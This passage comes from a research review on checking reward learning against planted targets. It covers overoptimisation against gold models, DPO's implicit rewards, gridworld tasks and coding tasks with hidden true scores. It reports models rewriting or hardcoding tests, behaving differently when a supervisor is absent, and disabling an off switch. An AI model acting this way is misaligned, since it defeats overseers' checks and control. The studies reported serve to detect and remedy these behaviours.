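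| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% | 26.9% | 48.6% |

The improved policy in the first row gained 39 percentage points over standard training, but it did no better than standard training did in the other paper. The set-ups differed in several ways, including the training algorithm and the strength of the KL penalty. The size of a gain therefore depends heavily on how badly standard training goes. However, early stopping would not have closed the gap in Ono and colleagues' own experiment, because standard training's highest gold score was below their method's final score. With a larger policy, Qwen 2.5 3B, the win rate on summaries rose only from 89.9% to 91.2%, according to a different gold judge.

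Ensembles did poorly in the same experiments. With Pythia 1B, an ensemble using the disagreement penalty won only 6.1% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the policy before reinforcement learning. On summaries, it did worse than standard training with all four policies, but it did better on both chatbot tests. Ono and colleagues used three smaller proxies to keep the total size similar, but larger proxies did not help Pythia 1B. They cite earlier evidence that policies can still exploit errors shared by every member of an ensemble.

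Ono and colleagues also used the planted target for tuning, choosing the settings for every method, including their own, by the gold win rate. A developer with human labels could not easily do the same. The comparison is even-handed, but the win rates show what each method can do when it is tuned on the same target used to score it.

The length of the test matters too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, changed how much a proxy rewarded features such as headings, lists and closing summaries. They ranked six such edits by their effect on the gap between the proxy score and a gold score, which was the average of two stronger reward models. Samples taken before training predicted the ranking after 20 to 30 steps with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the ranking had largely reversed and its correlation with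 the forecast was −0.77, so a short test would have picked the wrong edits. The reversal does not affect every kind of change, since three replacement reward models trained on more data kept the same order throughout.

### When the gold model resembles the proxy

The main objection to all these tests is that the gold model is also a neural network, often one similar to the proxy. Networks trained on similar text may share tendencies, such as giving high scores to long answers. A proxy might therefore learn the gold model's errors more easily than human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not carry over to real labellers because reward models are substantially correlated. If so, a gold-model test would understate overoptimisation and could favour remedies that merely make the proxy more like the gold model.

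Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, raise this problem about their own story-writing experiment. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained on Reddit votes for stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The proxies were smaller versions of Qwen3, with up to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a verdict straight away, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

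The reasoning proxies predicted the gold model's choices more accurately on existing stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, policies trained with the direct proxies reached a higher peak gold rating. This may be because direct verdicts give a better training signal, or it may be because the gold model also gave direct verdicts, which made the direct proxies more like it.

Raychev and colleagues had another judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compare stories from the best policies in two of the eight settings. The gold ratings differed by 135 and 269 Elo points, which on the usual scale would mean win rates of about 69% and 82% for the direct proxies. The second judge preferred their stories in 17 of 40 cases (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%), or 52.5% overall (95% confidence interval 41.7% to 63.1%). The check was small, and the second judge also belonged to the Qwen3 family, but the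 result does not support an advantage as large as the gold ratings imply.

In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a direct proxy began with the same line, despite their high ratings. Anyone who read several of them would notice this defect, but the gold model compared only two stories at a time.

A policy can thus learn to exploit both the proxy and the gold model. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) points out that such a test still treats the gold model's judgements as correct when they no longer match human preferences. As a check, the paper also uses GPT-4 to grade the answers, and counts a policy as exploiting the gold model if its gold score improves while its GPT-4 grade gets worse.

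Some evidence suggests that parts of a gold model's scoring are easy to copy. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) tried to reproduce a gold score with simple hand-written rewards. Rewarding length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then lowered it. A reward that combined several features rose steadily with the gold score. A target that a short formula can follow is not a demanding substitute for human values, though this result does not show that human judgement is harder to copy, since the same formula might also track what people like.

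How well a gold model matches human judgement depends on the task. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) reports validation accuracies of 92.8% for a gold model that judged whether film reviews were positive and 73.6% for one that judged summaries. The lower figure may reflect disagreement among people rather than a fault in the model, since human labellers typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. Both accuracies were measured on ordinary answers, and a gold model may be less accurate on the unusual ones that a heavily optimised policy produces.

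The usual reply to the objection is to make the gold model much larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues explain that this is meant to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, about 160 times the size of the proxies in their main tests. Gao and colleagues' gold model, however, was only twice the size of their largest proxy, and Raychev and colleagues' was little more than twice the size of theirs.

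A large size difference makes it harder for the proxy to copy the gold model exactly, but it does not remove tendencies the two networks share. Using different model families should do more to reduce those tendencies. Aouad and colleagues did both, with a gold model based on Llama and proxies based on Qwen3, and still found a smooth relationship between data and the peak gold score. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

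Neither change makes a gold model behave like a group of people. The Atari experiments showed that people's judgements depart from a score in patterns that randomly flipped labels cannot reproduce. Gao and colleagues identify a second source of overoptimisation that their design leaves out, the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. For example, a labeller may pick an answer that only appears to be right. Their design has no such gap because the gold score defines what is right.

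The rise and fall of the true score is therefore a more secure finding than exactly where it peaks. Coste and colleagues note that several studies with human labels anecdotally report the same decline. The gains from particular remedies have less support outside the gold-model setting. The off-policy correction was also tested with GPT-4.1 Nano, a general-purpose language model, which both labelled the training data and graded the results. The correction raised the win rate from 57.0% with standard training to 70.4%. This shows that the remedy does not depend on one particular gold model, but the judge was still a language model.

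A more direct test is to train policies on different reward models and ask people to compare the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this on a large crowdsourcing platform in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They describe a full training run for every reward model as prohibitively expensive, so they used the human verdicts to find cheaper measurements that predict them. According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor they found was accuracy on human preferences. Raychev and colleagues found instead that more accurate proxies usually trained worse policies, but they measured both accuracy and success against a gold model.

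## Preference optimisation and the recovery of known rankings and principles

Unlike the methods in the gold-model experiments, direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not train a separate proxy reward model, so the experimenter must infer from the policy what the method recovered. The policy's implicit reward can be correct even when the policy ranks answers in the wrong order.

### The reward inside the policy

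The reference model, π_ref, is the policy as it stood before preference training. As in the earlier two-answer example, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, written π*, multiplies each of its probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescales them. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward of an answer y to a prompt x:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the total that the rescaling divides by. It is the same for every answer to a prompt, so its term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The remaining term is the implicit reward. DPO adjusts the policy until differences in implicit reward predict the teacher's choices. With unlimited data from a Bradley–Terry teacher and perfect training, the implicit reward equals the planted reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

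*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) tested whether DPO recovers known utilities in mathematical reasoning. A model attempted 450 problems using eight strategies, and a small language model gave each attempt a utility between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. These utilities served as the planted target, much as a gold reward model's scores would. After DPO training on pairs built from them, the implicit reward was nearly linear in the utility (R² = 0.97).

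That is a close fit, but R² measures only how near the points lie to some line. The theory predicts a slope of one, and a slope of two could give the same R². The labels also differ from those in the proof. In the training pairs the better attempt always wins, whereas a Bradley–Terry teacher would choose it about 59% of the time at a utility gap of 0.35, the average in the pairs that compared strategies. When the better attempt always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, so the proof does not explain the fit, which may depend on when training stopped.

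### Right rewards, wrong rankings

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a language model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. It compares the probabilities themselves, rather than how much they have changed since training began, because they determine how likely the model is to write each answer.

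Even perfect training may not make a model favour the preferred answer in 100% of pairs. If a share α of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the ideal policy's ratio of A to B is the reference model's ratio multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). Suppose the reference model makes B 100 times as likely as A, and 73% of raters prefer A. At β = 1, the ratio of A to B rises from 0.01 to only 0.027, so B is still much more likely. At β = 0.1, it rises to about 209, so A is much more likely.

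Chen and colleagues used this formula to compute the accuracy that perfect optimisation would give, and compared it with the accuracy of four public chat models. They calculated this ideal accuracy from how real raters' preferences split, not from a planted target. The table gives the median ideal accuracy over a range of β, with and without an adjustment for answer length.

| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Length-adjusted accuracy | Length-adjusted ideal |
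|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 percentage points. Unadjusted accuracy falls below 50% partly because every extra word lowers an answer's probability, and people tend to prefer longer answers. Adjusting for length removes this penalty on longer answers, but models don't generate text from length-adjusted probabilities, so the adjusted figures are weaker evidence of how they behave.

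Other developers had trained these models on their own data, so some of the gap could come from testing them on unfamiliar preferences. Chen and colleagues ruled this out as the whole explanation in a second experiment, where they trained three models with DPO and tested them on the training pairs themselves. In the run they describe in detail, which used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point. The loss fell mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

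The model ranks a pair correctly only when its loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc), where σ is the logistic function and c is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reference model makes the rejected answer than the preferred one. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall below 0.31 for a pair with c = 10, and below 0.007 for a pair with c = 50. Training usually stops long before the loss gets that low.

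Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a model with low ranking accuracy is not necessarily bad. They had GPT-4 compare a model's answers with a baseline's during training. The model's win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Ranking accuracy is a problem for a planted-target test because it mixes what the model learned through the method with what the reference model already favoured.

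### When DPO reaches the planted optimum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and reward-model training share an objective only if, for every pair,

log[π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected)] > −(planted reward gap)/β.

In words, the reference model must not favour the rejected answer so strongly that the reward cannot make up the difference.

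To illustrate their counterexample with numbers, let A and B have planted rewards of 2 and 1, let β = 1, and let the reference model give A 10% and B 90%. The condition fails because the reference model favours B by 9 to 1, and a one-point reward gap can overcome a ratio of only 2.7 to 1. The optimal policy under the KL penalty gives A 23% and B 77%, so the worse answer is still more likely. If every label names A as the winner, raising A's probability from 23% to 45% lowers the DPO loss from 0.31 to 0.13. DPO therefore favours the new policy over the one that reward-model training aims for.

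The calculation is correct, but its result does not depend on the condition. A reference model that gives A and B 50% each satisfies the condition, and the same shift lowers its loss by the same amount. The loss falls because the labels are one-sided. If the teacher instead follows the Bradley–Terry formula and picks B 27% of the time, the shift raises the average loss from 0.58 to 0.66, and the original policy is the best one whether or not the condition holds. Yang and colleagues note that the algebra behind DPO holds either way. Their condition is better read as a test of whether the optimum that both methods share ranks the preferred answer first.

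It still matters under that reading. Yang and colleagues found that it failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect ideals in the table above. The difference probably comes from the size of the rewards. Their average reward gap was about 0.02, so under Bradley–Terry a teacher would pick the better answer barely more than half the time. The earlier ideals came from shares of raters, and agreement among raters implies much larger gaps. The 45.5% figure is therefore only as reliable as the scale of the reward scores.

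Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a margin that pushes the preferred answer further ahead, and the margin is larger when the reference model gives the answers low probability. To test it, they trained reference models on rejected answers. Starting from the mildest of these, CPO won 27.6% of comparisons on a chatbot benchmark after an adjustment for length, against 17.2% for DPO. These win rates don't measure how the margin distorts the implicit reward gap, which by their formula becomes the planted gap plus the margin. In the example, a margin of 2 would raise A to 69% and correct the ranking, but the policy would then imply a reward gap of 3 instead of the planted 1.

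One-sided labels are common because many datasets record a single verdict per pair. They also arise by design when a developer draws N answers, has a teacher pick the best, and pairs it with another from the same batch. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs when a hidden reward decides the winners. In the cleanest case, the rejected answer is drawn separately, so it is sometimes better than the chosen one. The learned reward then preserves the planted ranking, but its values depend on how the answers are sampled. With three equally likely answers and N = 2, the learned rewards are 0.51, 0 and −1.10, whether the planted rewards are 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0.

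When both answers come from the same batch, the chosen one always wins, and the learned gaps grow without limit unless the developer caps them. With a cap, the result approaches the clean case as N increases. But a larger N leaves few comparisons between middling answers in the data, because the winners cluster near the top. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when generating answers takes the most resources.

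### Targets written in words

A planted ranking can also come from rules in plain language, which the method must then state. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from preferences instead and looks for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce those preferences.

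Findeis and colleagues show a language model one preference pair at a time and ask it for rules that might explain the choice. They group similar rules and keep one from each group. A model then applies every remaining rule to the whole dataset, and they discard the rules that do not help and rank the rest by correct votes minus wrong ones. The final list has five principles in most of the experiments. When they replaced the testing step with a random choice of rules, agreement on one planted dataset fell from 87% to 52%.

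Three datasets were built from known rules, with ten pairs for each rule. The table shows how often GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced the labels when asked only for the better answer, and when given the recovered principles.

| Dataset | Planted rules | No principles | Recovered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry | 38% | 87% |
| Aligned | Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
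| Unaligned | The aligned labels reversed | 0% | 84% |

The unaligned result is the most striking because the principles led the model to reverse its usual judgement on most pairs. But all three scores come from the same 30 pairs used to produce the principles, so they show that the list summarises those pairs, but not whether it would work on new ones.

On the aligned data, the principles in the best published list favour accurate information, direct answers and a positive, helpful tone. These are close to the planted rules, except that eagerness replaces politeness. On the unaligned data, one recovered principle favours incorrect details about the US capital. Every truthfulness pair used a question asking for that capital, so the data could not distinguish a general rule about truth from a rule about one city.

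On the orthogonal data, the best list favours cats and lemon ice cream, as planted. Two of its five principles favour blue, although the stated rule is green over blue. It is likely that the labels favoured blue and that the description of the planted rule reversed the colours. The list reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, and if the ten colour labels had favoured green, a list that favoured blue could hardly have scored above 20. If so, grading the list only against the stated rules would mark a correct answer as an error.

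### The same principles, different decisions

How well a list of principles reproduces preference labels depends on the model applying it. Findeis and colleagues tested principles written by GPT-4o on real preferences that they had reversed. GPT-4o matched 66% of the held-out labels when it applied these principles, while GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 39%.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of turning a list of principles into a final choice, which it calls executors, across three real preference datasets and six language models. One executor was a language model that read the whole list and chose an answer. The other took a separate vote on each principle and followed the majority. Given identical principles, the two chose the same answer in 73.4% of cases. They matched the human labels 64.5% and 60.7% of the time,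 and two executors with independent errors at those rates would agree in about 53% of cases. Rewriting vague principles and dropping weak ones raised agreement between the executors to 78.4%.

Some of the disagreement is over individual principles. When two different models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they picked the same answer about 72% of the time. One model asked repeatedly picked the same answer 80.5% of the time, so part of the disagreement is noise and part comes from the models interpreting the principles differently.

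The rest comes from the relative weights of the principles, which a list leaves out. The planted reward in the opening example gave a point per correct fact and subtracted one per 50 words. A method might correctly recover both "prefer more correct facts" and "prefer shorter answers". These principles conflict when the choice is between a four-fact answer of 100 words and a two-fact answer of 50, and the list does not specify that one fact is worth 50 words. An executor will pick the long answer if it puts facts first and the short one if it puts brevity first.

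Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with its executor. A constitution that names the right considerations has therefore only partly recovered a planted target. To support a stronger claim, it must also reproduce the planted choices on new pairs, preferably with an executor that had no part in writing it. The three synthetic datasets cannot support that claim even for simple rules, because each pair was built around a single rule and the executor never had to settle a conflict.

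## Tasks with a visible score and a hidden true score

In the gold-model experiments, the proxy is flawed because a network learns it from a limited number of comparisons. An experimenter can also build in a flaw deliberately, then train the learner on a visible score and grade it on a hidden true score, which is the planted target.

These tasks work only if the two scores can diverge and the true score is exact and easy to compute, so that the experimenter can check every attempt. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Countdown-Code* that the usual training tasks each fail one of these requirements. In mathematics problems with a known answer, the reward for matching the answer is almost the same as the goal, so a model has little to exploit. Large programming tasks contain loopholes, but checking whether a model has really done the work takes a lot of effort and judgement.

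### Small grids with two scores

The design goes back to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small tasks from the AI company DeepMind. An agent moves one cell at a time on a board of at most 10 by 10 cells. It trains on a reward, R, and a second function, R*, gives the hidden score.

| Task | What the agent should do | How it can earn visible reward without doing so |
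|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Sail clockwise laps | Step back and forth on one arrow |
| Tomato watering | Keep the tomatoes watered | Put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered |
| Absent supervisor | Always avoid a penalised cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is there to impose the penalty |
| Side effects | Leave a box where it can be moved back | Push the box into a corner on the shortest route |
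| Off switch | Accept that it may be switched off | Press a button that disables the switch |

The boat race takes place on a ring of eight cells, four of which carry arrows. Each step subtracts 1 point, and entering an arrow cell in the right direction adds 3. A lap therefore earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps. An agent that steps onto an arrow and back again earns points at the same rate, 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps. The hidden score, R*, is the number of clockwise steps minus the number of anticlockwise steps. Over 100 steps, both agents collect about 50 points of visible reward, but the agent that completes laps scores 100 on R* and the one that steps back and forth scores 0.

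Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms of the time on these tasks. On the first four, both earned high visible reward and did badly on R*. In the off-switch task, only one learned to press the button.

### The same grids for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the grids as text to four large language models. The prompt included the grid and the allowed moves, but no mention of a goal or reward. Each model played 100 episodes of each task, with at most 50 steps per episode. The table gives average scores for two of the models.

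| Task | GPT-5-mini, visible | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, visible | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Tomato watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Absent supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Side effects | 41.2 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Off switch | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In the boat race, a perfect 50-step episode earns 25 visible points and 50 hidden points, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to that. GPT-5-mini tended to get stuck stepping on and off one arrow. In the side-effects task, the hidden penalty is at most 10 points, so gaps of 6.4 and 9.5 points between the visible and hidden scores mean that both models usually left the box where they could not move it back.

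A gap between the visible and hidden scores can appear even when a model is not exploiting the visible one. In the absent-supervisor task, the models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they often incurred the visible penalty too. A high hidden score can also result from a misunderstanding of the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 for accepting interruption because it misidentified the cell where the agent may be switched off as an object to pick up and moved straight into it.

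The models may also have failed because nobody had told them what the task was. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the Thinking version reached without instructions. They conclude that an unclear task is not the main cause. But this compares two different models, and the instruction closed about half of the gap between their scores.

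Training gives clearer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. All started near the minimum on both scores. In the boat race, the two largest models ended with about 22 visible points, close to the maximum of 25, and about 0 hidden points. In the absent-supervisor task, the largest model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden points. An agent that always crossed the penalised cell would lose 30 visible points in half its episodes, so it could not average more than 35. The model must therefore have learned to avoid the cell under supervision. The 15-point gap between its scores is what would result from crossing whenever the supervisor was away.

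Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix this with more precise credit for individual steps, a prompt that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and a bonus for randomness. None of these changed the outcome in the absent-supervisor task. They blame a lack of exploration, because the models settle on the first strategy that earns reward. But exploring more is unlikely to help when the intended behaviour earns no more visible reward than the alternative. Laps earn no more than stepping back and forth, and the detour earns less than crossing unsupervised. Leike and colleagues noted that a faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct it.

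### An arithmetic task with an editable test

Countdown-Code separates the two scores in a small programming task. The model receives several numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers by arithmetic to reach the target, using each number exactly once. One file holds the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and a second holds the test. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can change the test.

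The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if the answer is correct for the original numbers and target. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. In one puzzle, the target is 57 and the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10. A correct answer is 83 − 10 − 96 ÷ 6. One trained model rewrote the test so that it always passed. Another changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

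When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the proxy reward, only two learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up hacking in about 60% of its attempts. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

Developers often train a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning, and this step can change the result. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced unprompted. After training on this data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still almost never hacked, but reinforcement learning then raised its hacking rate to 96.3%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same training.

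In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the prior data at 2,000 solutions and varied the share that were hacks. Three smaller models began hacking sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19%, lower than the 60% it had apparently reached with no prior data. Honest examples may therefore offer some protection.

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests and hid the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder problems from the practice site LeetCode, the final rates were 14% and 10%. The models also cheated in a new way, by writing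 programs that returned the visible tests' expected outputs without computing them. These rates are less exact than the arithmetic ones because a language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

### How the cheating takes hold

Researchers call this failure reward hacking. Training uses only the visible score, and it cannot reinforce an exploit that the model never tries. If the model occasionally tries an exploit that raises the visible score more reliably than honest work does, the exploit becomes more common. The true score can then fall while the visible score keeps rising, as happens when a policy overoptimises a learned reward model.

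In Countdown-Code, the prior data made the first attempts more likely. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied the other condition, how much reward honest work earns. Wu and Tang trained two small models on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the tests. At first, the models wrote new tests that their own programs failed. The models then tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 training steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing them with print statements that could not fail.

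When Wu and Tang swapped the hard problems for easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to cheating. Limiting how many correct solutions could count towards each update made both models return to cheating sooner.

Models do not always learn to use available exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for them.

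### Testing remedies

With an exact true score, an experimenter can tell whether a remedy restores honest work or only stops the cheating. Khalifa and colleagues tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of which brought hacking below 20%. But a strict instruction not to change the test also reduced the true reward to zero, and a milder one left it at about 0.4. Lowering the reward for hacks worked better. The true reward recovered, even though a hack still earned 0.25 under the largest penalty, more than an honest failure. Removing the hacks from the prior data worked best, keeping hacking near zero and raising the true reward to about 0.78.

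Wu and Tang used a model's internal activity to estimate how much each attempt resembled taking a shortcut, and reduced its reward accordingly. This lowered Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. The share of LeetCode problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model trained without the loophole. A penalty based on another language model's judgement left hacking at 31.6%. When Wu and Tang's penalty was set to half the chosen strength, Phi-4-mini still hacked 84% of the time. A developer without the true score would have had no easy way to find the right strength.

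Exact labels are not enough if they define hacking too narrowly. In one experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a perfect detector removed every labeled hack from the training data, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. An attempt counted as a hack only if the model overwrote the test and failed to solve the problem. Attempts that overwrote the test but solved the problem stayed in the data, so training kept rewarding models for overwriting tests. Countdown-Code defines hacking in much the same way.

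A small amount of information about the true score can be enough to raise it substantially. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics without using the correct answers. Acting as its own judge, the model was asked whether each solution was correct, and the visible score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". Accuracy, the hidden score, rose from about 30% to over 90%, though the judge's scores may not explain the whole gain, since some Qwen models improve at mathematics even under random rewards.

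With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the visible score kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. Averaging the verdicts of four judges did not prevent the collapse. Giving the judge the correct answer for 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable. Giving it for 1% prevented the collapse, though accuracy fell slightly.

The model could not distinguish the solutions the judge would check against a known answer, so it could not limit its empty assurances to the others. The logarithm may help explain why 1% was enough. Raising the probability of "yes" from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the score, while a probability of 0.1% on a prompt with a known answer subtracts almost 7. The experiment used one small model and problems with short numerical answers, so it is unclear how well the remedy would work where correctness is harder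 to define.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave language models a different kind of hint on five of the gridworlds. After each round, the model received a list of which steps had been dangerous according to R*, but not why, and wrote itself new rules. In the side-effects task, Claude Sonnet 4.6's median hidden score was 43, the value of the safe route, compared with 35 when it learned only from the visible reward. False warnings on half of the safe steps lowered hidden scores by 15% on average, but by 59% in the absent-supervisor task.

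The warnings come from the planted target itself, which makes the test look circular. Gallego replies that a person can often notice that an action was dangerous without being able to write the rule that would prevent it. Gallego also reports that models which reflected on the visible reward alone became less safe, but this finding is weaker because the feedback told those models there were no safety warnings even when their actions were dangerous. In the boat race, Claude's median visible reward was also lower than with a fixed prompt (−5 against 10), so Claude was not exploiting that reward.

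### Whether a built-in loophole is artificial

An experimenter may learn little about ordinary training by watching a model use a loophole built for the test. Leike and colleagues address the related complaint that it is unfair to grade an agent on a score it cannot observe. They reply that real reward functions also leave out things their designers want, and that agents should follow the spirit of an objective. They treat the grids as a minimum check. An algorithm that fails on them is unlikely to be safe in more complicated settings, but passing does not show that it is safe.

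Wu and Tang concede that production systems do not usually let a model edit its own tests, and that removing that permission would be simpler than their remedy. They defend the set-up as a stress test that makes cheating easy to observe. This is reasonable for their findings about how hacking develops, but it does not show how often hacking occurs elsewhere.

Khalifa and colleagues make a stronger claim to realism. They cite reports of models tampering with tests in production training, and they point out that o4-mini produced the bad examples in their data without anyone planting them. Those examples are their best evidence, because a developer who filtered solutions by test results would keep the same kind of hack. However, their prompt asked for edited versions of both files and told the model it would earn reward only if the test passed, which encourages tampering more than ordinary work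 would.

Loopholes also arise by accident. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit that found 323 of 1,968 existing command-line tasks open to hacking, about one in six. But planted loopholes may be easier to exhaust than accidental ones. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched for loopholes in real regulations and in invented rules with planted flaws. They soon found most of the loopholes they would find in the invented rules, but they kept finding new ones in the real regulations after earlier ones had been closed. Models trained on the real regulations also found more of the planted loopholes than models trained on the invented rules, with a largest difference of over 15 percentage points.

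The rate of cheating is the hardest result to generalize to real research. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading AI agents artificial data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Shortcuts in real research are subtler, as the paper acknowledges, and agents may find fewer of them. The paper is therefore not justified in calling its result a lower bound on how often agents take such shortcuts when they are available.

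## Tests that a wrong reward also passes

Rentschler and Roberts trained a small model on its own verdicts, and it improved. The verdicts may not account for all of that improvement, because some related models improve at mathematics even when the reward is random. Other planted-target tests have the same weakness. A trained system may score well on the target because of its earlier training, the data or the training algorithm, rather than the evidence supplied about the target.

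### A control with the wrong reward

To check whether a gain comes from what the reward teaches about the target, an experimenter can repeat the run with a wrong reward and keep everything else the same. Suppose a model scores 50 on the planted target before training, 90 after training with the true reward, and 85 after training with a random reward. The random reward contains no information about the target, so the experimenter can credit only 5 of the 40 points gained to the true reward's information. Even those 5 points are doubtful if repeated runs with random rewards score anywhere from 75 to 92.

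This result would mean that even an informative reward can do only slightly better than a useless one on this test, so the test is a poor way to compare methods. The result would not show that the true reward is uninformative.

The right control depends on the training algorithm. A zero reward suits algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour, because they still learn when every reward is the same. The usual algorithm for training language models on mathematics compares several answers to one question, so equal rewards produce no change and the control has to be a random reward. A reversed reward is the harshest control, since it penalises what the target favours.

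*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reward drawn independently of the question, the answer and the training history carries no information about which answers are correct. The proof requires that no other training decision depends on correctness. An experimenter who stops training when the test score peaks, or keeps only the best of several random runs, breaks this condition and makes random rewards look better than they are.

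### Good policies from zero and reversed rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains a policy from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that made the recordings, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward.

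Pessimistic algorithms and narrow data together cause this. Offline algorithms can't try actions to see what happens, so most are designed to treat anything missing from the recordings as bad. The recordings often stop when the robot falls. An agent that avoids unfamiliar states for long enough therefore has to stay upright, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

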